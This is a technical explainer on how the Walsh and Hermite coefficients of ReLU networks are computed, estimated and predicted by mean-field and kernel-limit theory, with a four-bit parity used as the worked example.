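With z = w · x, the first part is a weighted sum of single bits, so it has components of degree 1 only. The second part, |w · x|/2, stays the same if every bit changes sign. A parity of odd degree changes sign, so the contributions of x and −x to their overlap cancel. A ReLU unit of this form therefore has no component on any parity of odd degree 3 or higher, whatever its weights, and neither does any sum of such units. If the target is a three-bit parity, the network's mean squared error is at least 1, the error it would get by always outputting zero.

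The same split explains why ReLU's Hermite coefficients are zero at odd degrees from 3 upwards, since a standard Gaussian is also symmetric about zero. Other activation functions have zero coefficients at other degrees. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a constant plus an odd function, so a sigmoid unit overlaps only with the constant and odd parities.

The restriction disappears if each unit has a bias, a constant b that it adds to w · x before applying the activation function. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 2 when all three bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its overlap with x₁x₂x₃ is 1/4 and its mean square activation is 1/2, so R rises from 0 to 1/8. Abbe and colleagues use this bias of −1 whenever the number of bits is odd. The networks of Göring and colleagues have no biases, but do not need them for their main target, a four-bit parity.

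*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that k + 1 ReLU units with biases are enough to compute a parity of k bits exactly. For three bits, with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, one such network is

x₁x₂x₃ = −ReLU(s + 4) + 2 ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1).

The units with biases of 1 and −1 have overlaps of −1/4 and 1/4 with the target, so each contributes 1/2 to the target's coefficient. The other two have zero overlap with the target and contribute nothing. Since s is never below −3, their ReLU inputs are never negative, and each unit just adds a constant and a multiple of s. These two units are still essential to the solution because they cancel the constant and single-bit terms that the first two produce.

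Networks with biases also learn odd parities in practice. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden ReLU units, each with a bias, on noisy observations of the bits. Average test accuracy was above 99.9% with each of three training algorithms for every parity of up to six bits, including the parities of three and five bits.

### Eight units that compute a four-bit parity

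For four bits, eight ReLU units without biases can compute the parity exactly. Each unit's input weights are a pattern of signs e = (e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄). The first sign is always +1, and the other three take all eight combinations. The output weight is −1/2 times the product of the signs. Leaving out the scale factor, the network is

f(x) = −(1/2) Σ_e e₁e₂e₃e₄ ReLU(e · x).

The following table shows a hand check of two inputs. Input P has all four bits equal to +1, so its parity is +1. Input Q has x₁ = −1 and the rest equal to +1, so its parity is −1. Units with the same number of minus signs behave alike on these inputs, so they share a row.

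| Minus signs in e | Number of units | Output weight | e · x on P | Total added to f on P | e · x on Q | Total added to f on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | +1/2 | 2 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | +1/2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Output | | | | +1 | | −1 |

The overlaps show that the network is right on the other 14 inputs too. To find the overlap of the unit with signs e, replace each bit x_j with e_j x_j. This does not change the input distribution, because the bits are fair and independent. It turns e · x into the plain sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and multiplies the parity by e₁e₂e₃e₄. The unit's overlap with the target is thus the −1/4 from the earlier table times e₁e₂e₃e₄. Multiplying by the output weight makes the signs cancel:

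a_e J_S(e) = (−1/2) × (−1/4) = 1/8.

Every unit contributes 1/8 to the target's coefficient, and the eight contributions add up to 1.

All the other coefficients must be zero. For a parity χ_T on a subset T of the four bits, the same substitution shows that a unit's contribution is a fixed number times the product of the signs e_j for the bits outside T. If T leaves out any of bits 2, 3 and 4, this product is +1 for half of the units and −1 for the other half, so the contributions cancel. The only other parity left to check is x₂x₃x₄, which leaves out only bit 1. Its product is e₁, which is +1 for every unit, so the contributions don't cancel, but each one is zero because a ReLU unit without a bias has no overlap with a parity of degree 3.

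| Degree of parity | Number of parities | Size of one unit's overlap with each | Share of the unit's mean square activation | Network's coefficient on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 9/32 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 16/32 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 6/32 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1 |

The output here consists entirely of the target function, although 31/32 of each unit's mean square activation comes from other functions. The units' small overlaps with the target add up to a coefficient of 1, while their much larger overlaps with other functions cancel. A coefficient of 1 therefore doesn't imply that the individual units resemble the target.

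The coefficient measures the average of the products a_i J_S(w_i), which is what "average unit" means here. Averaging the overlaps without the output weights would give zero in this network, because J_S is 1/4 for half of the units and −1/4 for the other half. Averaging the input weights wouldn't work either, because they average to (1, 0, 0, 0), and a unit with these weights computes ReLU(x₁), which has no overlap with the parity. Every unit in this network has the same product, but the identity does not require that, and a few units could supply nearly all of the total.

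A single step of gradient descent would produce this pattern of output weights. Abbe and colleagues train with the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the target and the output. The gradient of its mean with respect to a_i is −J_S(w_i), up to the scale factor. If the output weights start at zero, one step makes each of them proportional to its unit's overlap. Every product a_i J_S(w_i) is then positive or zero, so no unit reduces the network's alignment with the target. For four bits and input weights of ±1, the new output weights are a negative multiple of e₁e₂e₃e₄, as in the eight-unit network.

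Abbe and colleagues study the case where the target is the parity of all d bits. They prove that with random input weights of ±1 and on the order of d⁴ hidden units, one training step very likely gives an output with the correct sign on every input. With Gaussian input weights, they prove that noisy gradient descent on the same loss does no better than guessing unless the number of steps or units grows faster than any power of d. The gradient, which includes the overlaps, is exponentially small for Gaussian weights. Both kinds of weights can have the same typical size, so the difference comes from the overlaps.

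### Gaussian inputs

The overlap depends on the weights in a complicated way when the inputs are bits, but it has a simple formula when they are standard Gaussian. Let w and v be unit vectors, and let the basis function be h_p(v · x), the normalised Hermite polynomial of degree p along the direction v. Rotating the axes does not change a standard Gaussian distribution, so we can point the first axis along v, which makes h_p(v · x) a member of the usual product basis.

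The formula needs the mean of h_k(z) h_p(u), where z = w · x and u = v · x. Both are standard Gaussian, and their correlation is ρ = w · v. The Hermite polynomials are the coefficients in a power series:

exp(sz − s²/2) = Σ_k s^k h_k(z) / √(k!).

Multiply this by the same series for u, with t in place of s, and take the mean. The mean of exp(sz + tu) is exp((s² + t² + 2stρ)/2), so the left side becomes exp(stρ), and

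Σ_k Σ_p s^k t^p E[h_k(z) h_p(u)] / √(k! p!) = exp(stρ) = Σ_p (stρ)^p / p!.

Every term on the right side has equal powers of s and t, so matching terms gives E[h_k(z) h_p(u)] = ρ^p if k = p, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical physics of deep learning* uses an equivalent result, known as Mehler's formula.

Now expand the activation function as φ(z) = Σ_k c_k h_k(z). Only the term with k = p overlaps with h_p(v · x), so

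J = c_p (w · v)^p.

The dot product w · v is the cosine of the angle between two directions in input space, while J is the inner product of two functions. The formula turns the first kind of alignment into the second. For the whole network, if every w_i has length 1, the coefficient of h_p(v · x) is

m = N^(1−γ) c_p × (1/N) Σ_i a_i (w_i · v)^p.

(For a ReLU unit whose weights have a different length, the length multiplies the overlap. For most other activation functions, c_p itself changes with the length.)

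The table gives the overlap of a ReLU unit with Hermite functions of four degrees.

| w · v | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.282 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0 | −0.0051 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0 | −0.000008 |

A unit's overlap with the target depends on c_p as well as on how closely its direction aligns with v. If c_p is zero, as it is for ReLU at p = 3, even a unit that points exactly along v has no overlap. If c_p is small, only a small share of a perfectly aligned unit's mean square activation lies on the target, such as 1.3% for ReLU at p = 4. A unit that points in the opposite direction, with w · v = −1, has the same overlap as a perfectly aligned one when p is even, but the sign flips when p is odd.

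The same reasoning covers products of different inputs. For Gaussian inputs, a ReLU unit's overlap with x₁x₂x₃x₄ is −0.399 w₁w₂w₃w₄. If the weight vector has length 1, the overlap is largest in absolute value, about 0.025, when each weight is 1/2 in absolute value. The counterpart on four fair bits, with the same weights, has an overlap of 1/8 in absolute value, five times as large, so the input distribution affects both the basis and the overlap.

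The power p also determines which units dominate the average. In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a dot product of about 0.1 with v. At p = 1, ten such units contribute as much as one perfectly aligned unit, provided that all the output weights have the same size and the ten contributions have the same sign. At p = 4, it takes 10,000 such units to match the aligned one.

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, apply the power rule to a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same shape. They write the student's error as a sum over Hermite degrees, where the degree-p term depends on the pth powers of the dot products between hidden units' weight vectors, within each network and between the two. In their setting, the number of hidden units grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and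 before training a typical dot product between a student unit and a teacher unit is of order 1/√d. Summed over all pairs of units, the squares of these dot products still noticeably affect the error, but their fourth powers become negligible as d grows. The student can therefore learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function through weak alignment spread over many units. It can learn the higher-degree parts only if a sizable fraction of its units align strongly with individual teacher units.

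## How are the coefficients measured, and how many are there?

The definition m_A = E[f(x) χ_A(x)] becomes an estimator when a sample average replaces the mean over all inputs. Draw n inputs from q, run the network on each, and compute

m̂_A = (1/n) Σ_μ f(x^μ) χ_A(x^μ),

where μ = 1, …, n labels the sampled inputs.

The network must not have trained on these inputs. A network that memorises its training examples matches a target χ_S on every one of them, so the estimate m̂_S from the training set would be 1 even if the true coefficient were close to zero. Held-out inputs are easy to get when the analyst can sample from q, as with random bits.

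### The standard error

The product f(x) χ_A(x) has mean m_A and variance E[f(x)² χ_A(x)²] − m_A². The average of n independent products therefore has standard error

√((E[f(x)² χ_A(x)²] − m_A²) / n).

A Walsh function squares to 1 on every input, so the standard error simplifies to √((E[f(x)²] − m_A²)/n). If the mean square output is 1, 10,000 inputs give a standard error of at most 0.01, however many bits the network takes. For functions that output ±1, *Lecture 18* (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026) shows that a sample of order (1/ε²) log(1/δ) puts the estimate within ε of the true coefficient with probability 1 − δ.

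Estimates of Hermite coefficients can be much noisier. Suppose the network computes exactly h₄(z) for a standard Gaussian z, so that its coefficient on h₄ is 1. The estimate is then the sample average of h₄(z)². Since the mean of h₄(z)⁴ is 639, the variance of h₄(z)² is 638, and the standard error with 10,000 inputs is √(638/10,000) ≈ 0.25. The error is large because rare values of z far from zero contribute much of the average, and a sample may contain too many or too few of them. If a network computes a parity, the estimate of its coefficient on that parity has no sampling error, because the product of the output and the parity is 1 on every input.

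### Leakage between basis functions

The noise has a second interpretation. Substituting f = Σ_B m_B χ_B into the estimator gives

m̂_A = Σ_B m_B G_AB, where G_AB = (1/n) Σ_μ χ_A(x^μ) χ_B(x^μ).

If the basis were orthonormal on the sample, G_AB would be 1 for A = B and 0 otherwise, and the estimate would be exact. Walsh functions always give G_AA = 1, but for A ≠ B, G_AB is the sample average of another Walsh function, which fluctuates around zero with standard deviation 1/√n. Each estimate therefore includes every other coefficient multiplied by a small random factor. These factors are uncorrelated, so the variances of the extra terms add up to Σ_{B≠A} m_B²/n, the same variance as before.

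Basis functions cannot all be mutually orthogonal on a sample that has fewer inputs than there are functions. On 10,000 inputs, for example, each function is a list of 10,000 values, and at most 10,000 such lists can be mutually orthogonal.

### Splitting the test error

Göring and colleagues use this estimator for m_S, the coefficient of their target. They also compute the network's mean square output on the held-out inputs, F. Together these give the two parts of the test error, the missing part of the target and the unwanted output:

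½(1 − m_S)² + ½(F − m_S²).

In the earlier example with m_S = 0.8 and F = 0.7, the standard error of m_S with 10,000 inputs is only √(0.06/10,000) ≈ 0.002, because most of the output is the target.

Their general formula also includes g, the mean square of the target on the held-out sample. The formula's two parts add up to the measured error only if g = 1 or m_S = ±1. For a Walsh function g is always 1, but for h₄ with 10,000 inputs it typically differs from 1 by about 0.25. For any g, the error can be split as ½g(1 − m_S/g)² + ½(F − m_S²/g).

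The second term combines all the unwanted output into one number, but it doesn't identify the functions responsible. Identifying them requires estimating other coefficients, and there are very many of those.

### Too many coefficients

The parity experiments use 35 input bits, so there are 2^35, or about 34 billion, Walsh coefficients. A large computer can compute all of them exactly by running the network once on every input and applying the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which computes the coefficients together. Storing the outputs in single precision takes 137 gigabytes, and the transform takes about 1.2 trillion additions and subtractions. But each extra bit doubles the work, and 100 bits would require about 10^30 runs.

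A common shortcut is to estimate only the coefficients of low degree. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes this "low-degree algorithm", which works from random examples and suits functions whose squared coefficients lie mostly at low degree. For 35 bits, the number of parities of degree 4 or less is

1 + 35 + 595 + 6,545 + 52,360 = 59,536.

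Suppose the output has mean square 1 but consists only of parities of higher degree than those measured. The true values of all 59,536 measured coefficients are then zero. With 10,000 inputs, each estimate still has a standard error of 0.01. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.044 in absolute value, which could be mistaken for a small real effect. The squares of the estimates will add up to about 59,536 × 0.0001 ≈ 6, although by Parseval's theorem the squares of all 34 billion true coefficients add up to 1.

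There are two ways to remove this bias. One is to subtract the estimated noise from each square:

m̂_A² − (mean of f² χ_A² − m̂_A²)/(n − 1).

The expected value of this expression is m_A². In the example, the corrected total is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.035 if the network outputs only ±1. The other way is to split the sample in half, estimate m_A on each half, and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the product also has expected value m_A². With 5,000 inputs in each half, the standard deviation of the total is about 0.049.

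The corrected total also shows whether the shortcut was justified. If the total is 0.95 and the mean square output is 1, higher degrees account for only about 0.05, up to sampling error.

Splitting the sample also helps with individual coefficients. An analyst who picks the largest estimates and reports those same values will overstate the coefficients, because some were picked partly because their errors were positive. Selecting coefficients on one half of the sample and measuring them on the other avoids this.

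### Testing a known function, searching for unknown ones

Göring and colleagues know the target in advance, so they need one coefficient and face none of these difficulties. An analyst who does not know what a network has learned has to search, and a larger search needs a higher threshold. For 10,000 inputs and a mean square output of 1, the approximate figures are:

| Coefficients examined | Absolute value that the largest pure-noise estimate exceeds 5% of the time | Sum of squares from noise |
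|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| 59,536 | 0.049 | 6 |
| 2^35 | 0.071 | 3.4 million |

The threshold rises slowly as the number of estimates grows. A coefficient of 0.1 would stand out even among all 34 billion estimates, so 10,000 inputs contain enough information to identify it. The obstacle is the computation needed to find it. *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding the important coefficients from working with a known set, and notes that Parseval's theorem alone does not find them.

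### Searching with chosen inputs

One way to find all coefficients above a threshold θ came from cryptography. Goldreich and Levin introduced the main idea in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions* in 1989, and two years later Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned it into a search for these coefficients. Rubinfeld and Peng present it as a tree search over the input bits.

The search first divides all parities into those that include bit 1 and those that do not, then divides each group by bit 2, and so on. The weight of a group is the sum of its squared coefficients. If the weight is below θ², the group cannot contain a coefficient of size θ or more, so the search discards it. All the weights at one level add up to the mean square output, which is 1 for a function that outputs ±1, so at most 1/θ² groups at that level can have a weight of θ² or more.

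The method depends on estimating a group's weight without listing its members. Suppose the search has decided on the first k bits, and U is the set of those bits that the group's parities include. Draw the remaining bits z once and the first k bits twice, independently, as y and y′. Then average

f(y, z) χ_U(y) f(y′, z) χ_U(y′)

over many such draws. For a fixed z, averaging f(y, z) χ_U(y) over y removes every parity outside the group and leaves Σ_T m_{U∪T} χ_T(z), where T runs over subsets of the remaining bits. Because y and y′ are independent, the average of the product is the square of this sum. Averaging over z then gives Σ_T m_{U∪T}², by Parseval's theorem.

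For a parity of bits 1 to 4, the group of parities that include bit 1 has weight 1 and the other group has weight 0, so the search can discard half of all parities immediately. Testing bits one at a time would not detect this parity, because the output has zero correlation with any single bit.

The two inputs in each pair must share z. At the first level of a 35-bit search, this means agreeing on 34 bits, and a random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 0.3% chance of containing even one such pair. The analyst therefore has to choose the inputs. Rubinfeld and Peng write that there is no known efficient method using uniform random samples alone. *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) explains that the problem is closely related to learning a parity from noisy examples. *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Feldman, 2002) points out that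 learning algorithms often can't choose their inputs, but an analyst with a trained network can, since the network will run on any input.

The search doesn't assume that the function is sparse, an advantage that *Implementation Issues in the Fourier Transform Algorithm* emphasises. But if a function has 10,000 coefficients of 0.01 and no others, their squares sum to 1, which satisfies Parseval's theorem, and a search with θ = 0.1 would correctly return an empty list.

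The search also takes more computation than the size of the tree suggests. With θ = 0.1, Rubinfeld and Peng's version must estimate each weight to within 0.0025. For a network that outputs ±1, it takes 2.56 million pairs of inputs per group to make this margin equal to four standard errors. If the network computes a pure parity, one group survives at each level, so the search estimates 70 weights and runs the network about 360 million times, roughly 1% of the runs needed to cover every input. In the worst case, 200 groups survive at each level and the search needs up to 72 billion runs, twice as many as exhaustive calculation. With 100 bits, exhaustive calculation is infeasible, and even the worst-case search needs far fewer runs.

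*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applies the search to TurboAE, a neural network that encodes messages so a receiver can correct transmission errors. The right threshold and number of queries were unknown, so the search was repeated ten times for each of seven query counts between 10 and 800. With too few queries, the list for one part of the code contained errors. Agreement between repeated runs is a useful check when the true coefficients are unknown.

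Chosen inputs are a problem when q is not uniform, because the search may run the network on inputs that never occur. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, met this problem when they treated the on/off states of hidden units as bits. They set the function to zero on every pattern absent from the data, which creates redundant coefficients. In their five-bit example, only four patterns occur, and on those four, bit 3 equals both bit 4 and the product of bits 1 and 2, while bit 5 is constant. Eight of the 32 Walsh functions are then identical on the data, including bit 3 alone and the product of all five bits. To return the simpler description, their search rejects a bit that overlaps too strongly with combinations of bits it has already accepted.

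### Sparse transforms

If only a few coefficients are large, an analyst can find them with far fewer runs. Sparse Walsh–Hadamard transforms, such as *SPRIGHT* (2015), rely on this assumption. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses one to explain the outputs of language models.

In SPEX, each input bit determines whether a word in a single prompt is kept or masked. For the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words individually assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. The input distribution is uniform over masks, so the coefficients describe how the model responds to masked versions of one sentence, not how it behaves on ordinary text.

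SPEX runs the model on a structured set of 256 masks. A transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every coefficient contributes to exactly one of them. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, sign changes can identify it. Flipping bit i in all the masks reverses the sum's sign if that coefficient's parity includes bit i, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. To avoid a separate set of runs for every word, SPEX flips chosen combinations of bits, using an error-correcting code that works for parities of up to about five words. It repeats the procedure with three different sets of masks to separate large coefficients that fall into the same sum. SPEX therefore requires control over the inputs and a function with few large coefficients, nearly all of low degree.

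Measuring the coefficients for 100 words takes about 20,000 runs of the model, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*. They cut the number of runs about tenfold by running the model with random words masked, fitting boosted decision trees to the outputs, and calculating the trees' coefficients. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit's accuracy. Even a short list can be hard to read, though. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that researchers struggle to interpret complex interactions between words.

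ProxySPEX removes the need for chosen masks by assuming that when a group of words has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on two tasks by taking the groups with the largest coefficients and dropping one word at a time. Over 80% of the resulting subgroups were also on the list of largest coefficients. A four-bit parity violates the assumption completely, since its only nonzero coefficient has degree 4. Decision trees grow by splitting on one variable at a time, and for a parity the first split can reduce the error only by chance. So although ProxySPEX works well on film reviews, it could miss the parity function that Göring and colleagues trained their networks to compute.

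## What determines the coefficients of a trained network?

Measuring m_S shows how much of the target a network has learned, but not why it learned that much or what more data would do. Göring and colleagues calculate the coefficients from the target, the training set, the network's width, the initial spread of its weights and the amount of noise in training. Their calculation requires a training method whose end result follows a known distribution.

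### Training as sampling

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training error. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and random noise, which keeps the weights moving. The step for one weight θ is

Δθ = −η(δθ + ∂L/∂θ) + √(2Tη) ξ.

Here L is the mean squared error on the P training examples, η is the learning rate, δ is the strength of the weight decay, and ξ is a standard Gaussian number drawn again at every step. The temperature T controls the size of the noise. Göring and colleagues use the whole training set at every step, so the added noise is the only source of randomness after initialization.

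If the steps are small, the distribution of the weights eventually settles at

p(θ) ∝ exp(−(δ|θ|²/2 + L)/T).

This is also the formula for a Bayesian posterior. The weight decay gives a Gaussian prior with variance T/δ, and the factor exp(−L/T) is a likelihood that favours weights with a low training error. Göring and colleagues choose the weight decay so that the prior is the same distribution that supplies the initial weights. Setting T = 2κ² then gives

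−ln p = Σ_i [a_i²/(2σ_a²) + d|w_i|²/(2σ_w²)] + L/(2κ²) + constant.

Weights are more probable when this quantity is lower. Here κ is the noise level, and a smaller κ makes the fit to the data matter more relative to the prior.

Because L is an average over examples, a larger training set at a fixed κ makes L a more accurate measure of the error over all inputs but does not give the data more weight. Bayesian statisticians usually sum the squared errors instead, and in that convention the noise variance per example would be κ²P.

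### Three terms from the training error

The network's output is a sum over hidden units, so its squared error contains products of pairs of units. Multiplying out L/(2κ²) gives a constant and three terms:

- The self-energy, Σ_i a_i² M(w_i)/(2κ²N^(2γ)), depends on each unit's mean square activation M. It makes large activations less probable, in addition to the effect of weight decay.
- The data coupling, −Σ_i a_i J_y(w_i)/(κ²N^γ), is the only term that involves the labels. J_y(w) is the mean of a unit's activation times the label. The term makes weights more probable if a_i and J_y(w_i) are large and have the same sign.
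- The interaction, Σ_{i≠j} a_i a_j G(w_i, w_j)/(2κ²N^(2γ)), depends on the mean product G of two units' activations. It is positive for two units that add the same thing to the output and negative for two units that cancel.

All means here are over the training inputs. The interaction between hidden units is the difficult part, because it prevents the posterior from splitting into a separate factor for each unit. A network with 512 hidden units has 130,816 pairs of them.

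### Replacing the other units with their average

For any one unit, the interaction depends on the others only through their combined output. Mean-field theory replaces that combined output with the network's mean output, Σ_A m_A χ_A. Each unit then has its own distribution:

−ln p(w, a) = a²/(2σ_a²) + d|w|²/(2σ_w²) + a²M(w)/(2κ²N^(2γ)) − (a/(κ²N^γ)) [J_y(w) − Σ_A m_A J_A(w)] + constant.

The square bracket is the unit's overlap with the residual, the part of the target that the average network does not yet produce. If the network computes the target, the bracket is zero and the data no longer favour any direction for the weights.

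Every unit is now an independent draw from the same distribution, but that distribution contains the unknown coefficients. They have to satisfy

m_A = N^(1−γ) ⟨a J_A(w)⟩ for every A,

where the angle brackets stand for the mean over the single-unit distribution. These are the fixed-point equations. One can solve them by guessing the coefficients, computing the distribution they imply, recalculating the coefficients from it, and repeating until they stop changing. Göring and colleagues represent the distribution with 512 simulated units and alternate between a few SGLD steps with a fixed residual and an update of the residual.

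Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, tested this kind of self-consistency. They trained a wide two-layer network on a function of two inputs, froze it, and trained 2,048 single units independently against its output. Together, the new units had nearly the same weight distribution as the original network and a similar error. When they repeated this with a network closer to the kernel limit, the new units did not reproduce that network's weight distribution.

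For a parity target χ_S and unlimited data, the fixed-point equations reduce to one. If m_A = 0 for every parity except the target, then reversing the sign of a weight w_j, and also of a when bit j belongs to S, leaves the single-unit distribution unchanged, because the bits are fair and independent. For any parity A other than S, some choice of j reverses the sign of a·J_A(w), so its mean must be zero. This is consistent with the assumption that m_A = 0, so only the equation for m_S remains.

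Given the input weights, the output weight a has a Gaussian distribution. Substituting its mean into the equation for m_S gives

m_S = (1 − m_S) (N^(1−2γ)/κ²) ⟨J_S(w)² / (1/σ_a² + M(w)/(κ²N^(2γ)))⟩.

The factor 1 − m_S is the part of the target that the network has not learned. As m_S grows, this factor shrinks and weakens the force that drives learning, which keeps m_S below 1.

For a four-bit parity, J_S²/M is at most 1/32 for these ReLU units, so this equation limits the mean-field network's m_S to at most N/(N + 32), or 0.94 for 512 units, even without noise. The earlier eight-unit network reaches 1 because the unwanted parts of its units' activations cancel exactly. When units are drawn independently, those parts cancel only on average, so large activations are still penalized.

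### The kernel limit

Now set γ = 1/2 and let the width go to infinity. The self-energy of a single unit shrinks as 1/N and the influence of the data on its weights vanishes too, so the input weights keep their initial distribution. The mean output weight shrinks only as 1/√N, however, and the fixed-point equation multiplies it by √N. The combined effect on the output therefore stays finite:

m_A = (σ_a²/κ²) Σ_B K_AB (y_B − m_B), where K_AB = ⟨J_A(w) J_B(w)⟩

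and the mean is over the initial weights. In the basis of the kernel's eigenfunctions, K_AB is zero unless A = B. Each coefficient then has its own equation, with the solution

m_A = y_A λ_A/(λ_A + τ), τ = κ²/σ_a².

Here y_A is the target's coefficient and λ_A is the kernel's eigenvalue, which equals the mean of J_A² over untrained units. This is kernel ridge regression, a standard method that fits data with a fixed similarity function and a penalty τ. (The proof in the appendix of Göring and colleagues ends with τ = κ²/(2σ_a²), but the last step drops a factor of 1/2 from the kernel. The formula in their main text is correct.)

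For fair bits, the Walsh functions are eigenfunctions, by the same sign-reversal argument. The initial distribution also treats all input bits alike, so all parities of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. With 35 bits and unit prior variances, the eigenvalues add up to 1/2, the mean square activation of an untrained unit. There are 52,360 four-bit parities, so each has an eigenvalue below 10⁻⁵. Averaging J_S² over the initial weights gives a much lower value, about 10⁻⁷.

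At κ = 0.005, τ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the kernel limit gives m_S ≈ 0.004 even with unlimited data. It does worse with finite data. *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data* (Göring, Nam and colleagues) reports that the number of examples kernel limits need for a k-bit parity grows as d^k. The kernel contains no information about which four bits matter, so only the data can distinguish the target from the other four-bit parities.

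### When does the target appear?

At finite width, the input weights can move. To find out when they do, start with a unit whose weights are all near zero in a network with m_S = 0, and give it the same small weight α on each of the k relevant bits. Its overlap with the target is Dα and its mean square activation is Cα², where D = −1/4 and C = 2 for four bits. Integrating over the output weight and keeping terms up to α² gives

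−ln p(α) = constant + (α²/2) [dk/σ_w² + σ_a²C/(κ²N^(2γ)) − σ_a²D²/(κ⁴N^(2γ))].

The first term in the bracket comes from weight decay, the second from the self-energy and the third from the data. While the bracket is positive, the most probable value of α is zero. When it turns negative, the small-weight state is unstable and the most probable α is nonzero.

The data term grows fastest as the noise falls because the data coupling enters twice. It first shifts the mean output weight by an amount proportional to J_S/κ². The shifted output weight then makes a larger overlap more probable, which contributes another factor of J_S/κ². The kernel limit lacks this feedback between the two layers because the input weights cannot respond.

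Setting the bracket to zero and solving for κ² gives the critical noise:

κ_c² = [√(C² + 4(dk/σ_w²)N^(2γ)D²/σ_a²) − C] / [2(dk/σ_w²)N^(2γ)/σ_a²].

With k = 4, d = 35, N = 512, γ = 1/2 and unit prior variances, κ_c² is 0.00092 and κ_c is about 0.03. At that point the three terms are approximately 140, 4 and −144, so nearly all the resistance comes from weight decay. Leaving out the self-energy gives a simpler approximation:

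κ_c² ≈ |D|σ_aσ_w/(N^γ√(dk)).

Thus more inputs, a wider network or a smaller overlap with the target all lower the noise at which learning can begin.

To get values of m_S below the critical noise, Göring and colleagues assume that the distribution of input weights has a sharp peak, and evaluate the equation for m_S at the peak. With unlimited data, the results for the four-bit parity are:

| Noise κ | m_S from the peak of the mean-field distribution | m_S in the kernel limit |
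|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

### Is the coefficient exactly zero before the onset?

Göring and colleagues describe the onset as a symmetry-breaking phase transition in which m_S is zero on one side and positive on the other. But m_S cannot be exactly zero in their equation, because the right-hand side contains the mean of J_S², which is positive whenever the weights have some spread. At κ = 0.05, above the critical noise, inserting the initial distribution of weights gives m_S ≈ 0.00003, about the same size as the kernel value.

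The zero in the table comes from assuming a sharp peak. Above the critical noise, the peak is at w = 0, where a ReLU unit outputs zero and so overlaps with nothing. Actual weights are spread around that point, and some of the units overlap slightly with the target.

Nothing keeps the coefficient at exactly zero, because the labels distinguish χ_S from −χ_S from the beginning. A magnet can have exactly zero magnetisation when there is no external field, since its two directions are then equivalent, but Göring and colleagues compare the data coupling to an external field. The difference between zero and a very small coefficient hardly matters in practice, since a coefficient of 0.00003 is far below the sampling error of an estimate from 10,000 inputs. For the same reason, the experiments can establish that the coefficient rises suddenly from a very small value, but not that it starts at exactly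 zero.

The assumption of a sharp peak is also questionable after the onset. At κ = 0.005 the peak is at a weight of about 0.11 on each relevant bit, a shift smaller than the spread that the approximation ignores, since the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1/√35 ≈ 0.17. The critical noise of 0.03 is therefore best treated as an estimate, and the coefficients in the table as a rough guide. Solving the fixed-point equations numerically avoids this problem because the simulated units keep their spread.

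### The parity experiment

Göring and colleagues compared the theory with networks trained on the parity of four out of 35 bits. The networks had 512 ReLU units and no biases, with γ = 1/2 and unit prior variances. They were trained with SGLD for up to 7.5 million steps. The experiment covered ten training-set sizes, from 10 to 10,000 examples, and seven noise levels, from 0.0005 to 0.1, with three runs for each combination.

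At κ = 0.005, the target coefficient of the trained networks stays near zero for small training sets, then rises abruptly at a threshold between 100 and 1,000 examples. The coefficient also rises abruptly in mean-field theory, but it grows smoothly in the kernel limit. A fixed kernel would need on the order of 35⁴, or 1.5 million, examples, so the trained networks do something that the kernel limit leaves out.

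Adding examples does not increase the weight of the data relative to the prior, so the threshold in P must come from sampling noise. In a small training set, the labels correlate by chance with functions unrelated to the target. Their correlation with each of the 35 single bits is typically about 1/√P. A ReLU unit whose weight vector has length 1 and points along these chance correlations has an overlap of about ½√(35/P) with the labels. A unit with a weight vector of the same length on the four relevant bits has a true overlap of only 1/8 in absolute value. The two overlaps are equal at P = 16 × 35 = 560, which is between 100 and 1,000. This estimate is rough because it ignores chance correlations with more complicated functions and the way the network's output gradually absorbs the linear ones.

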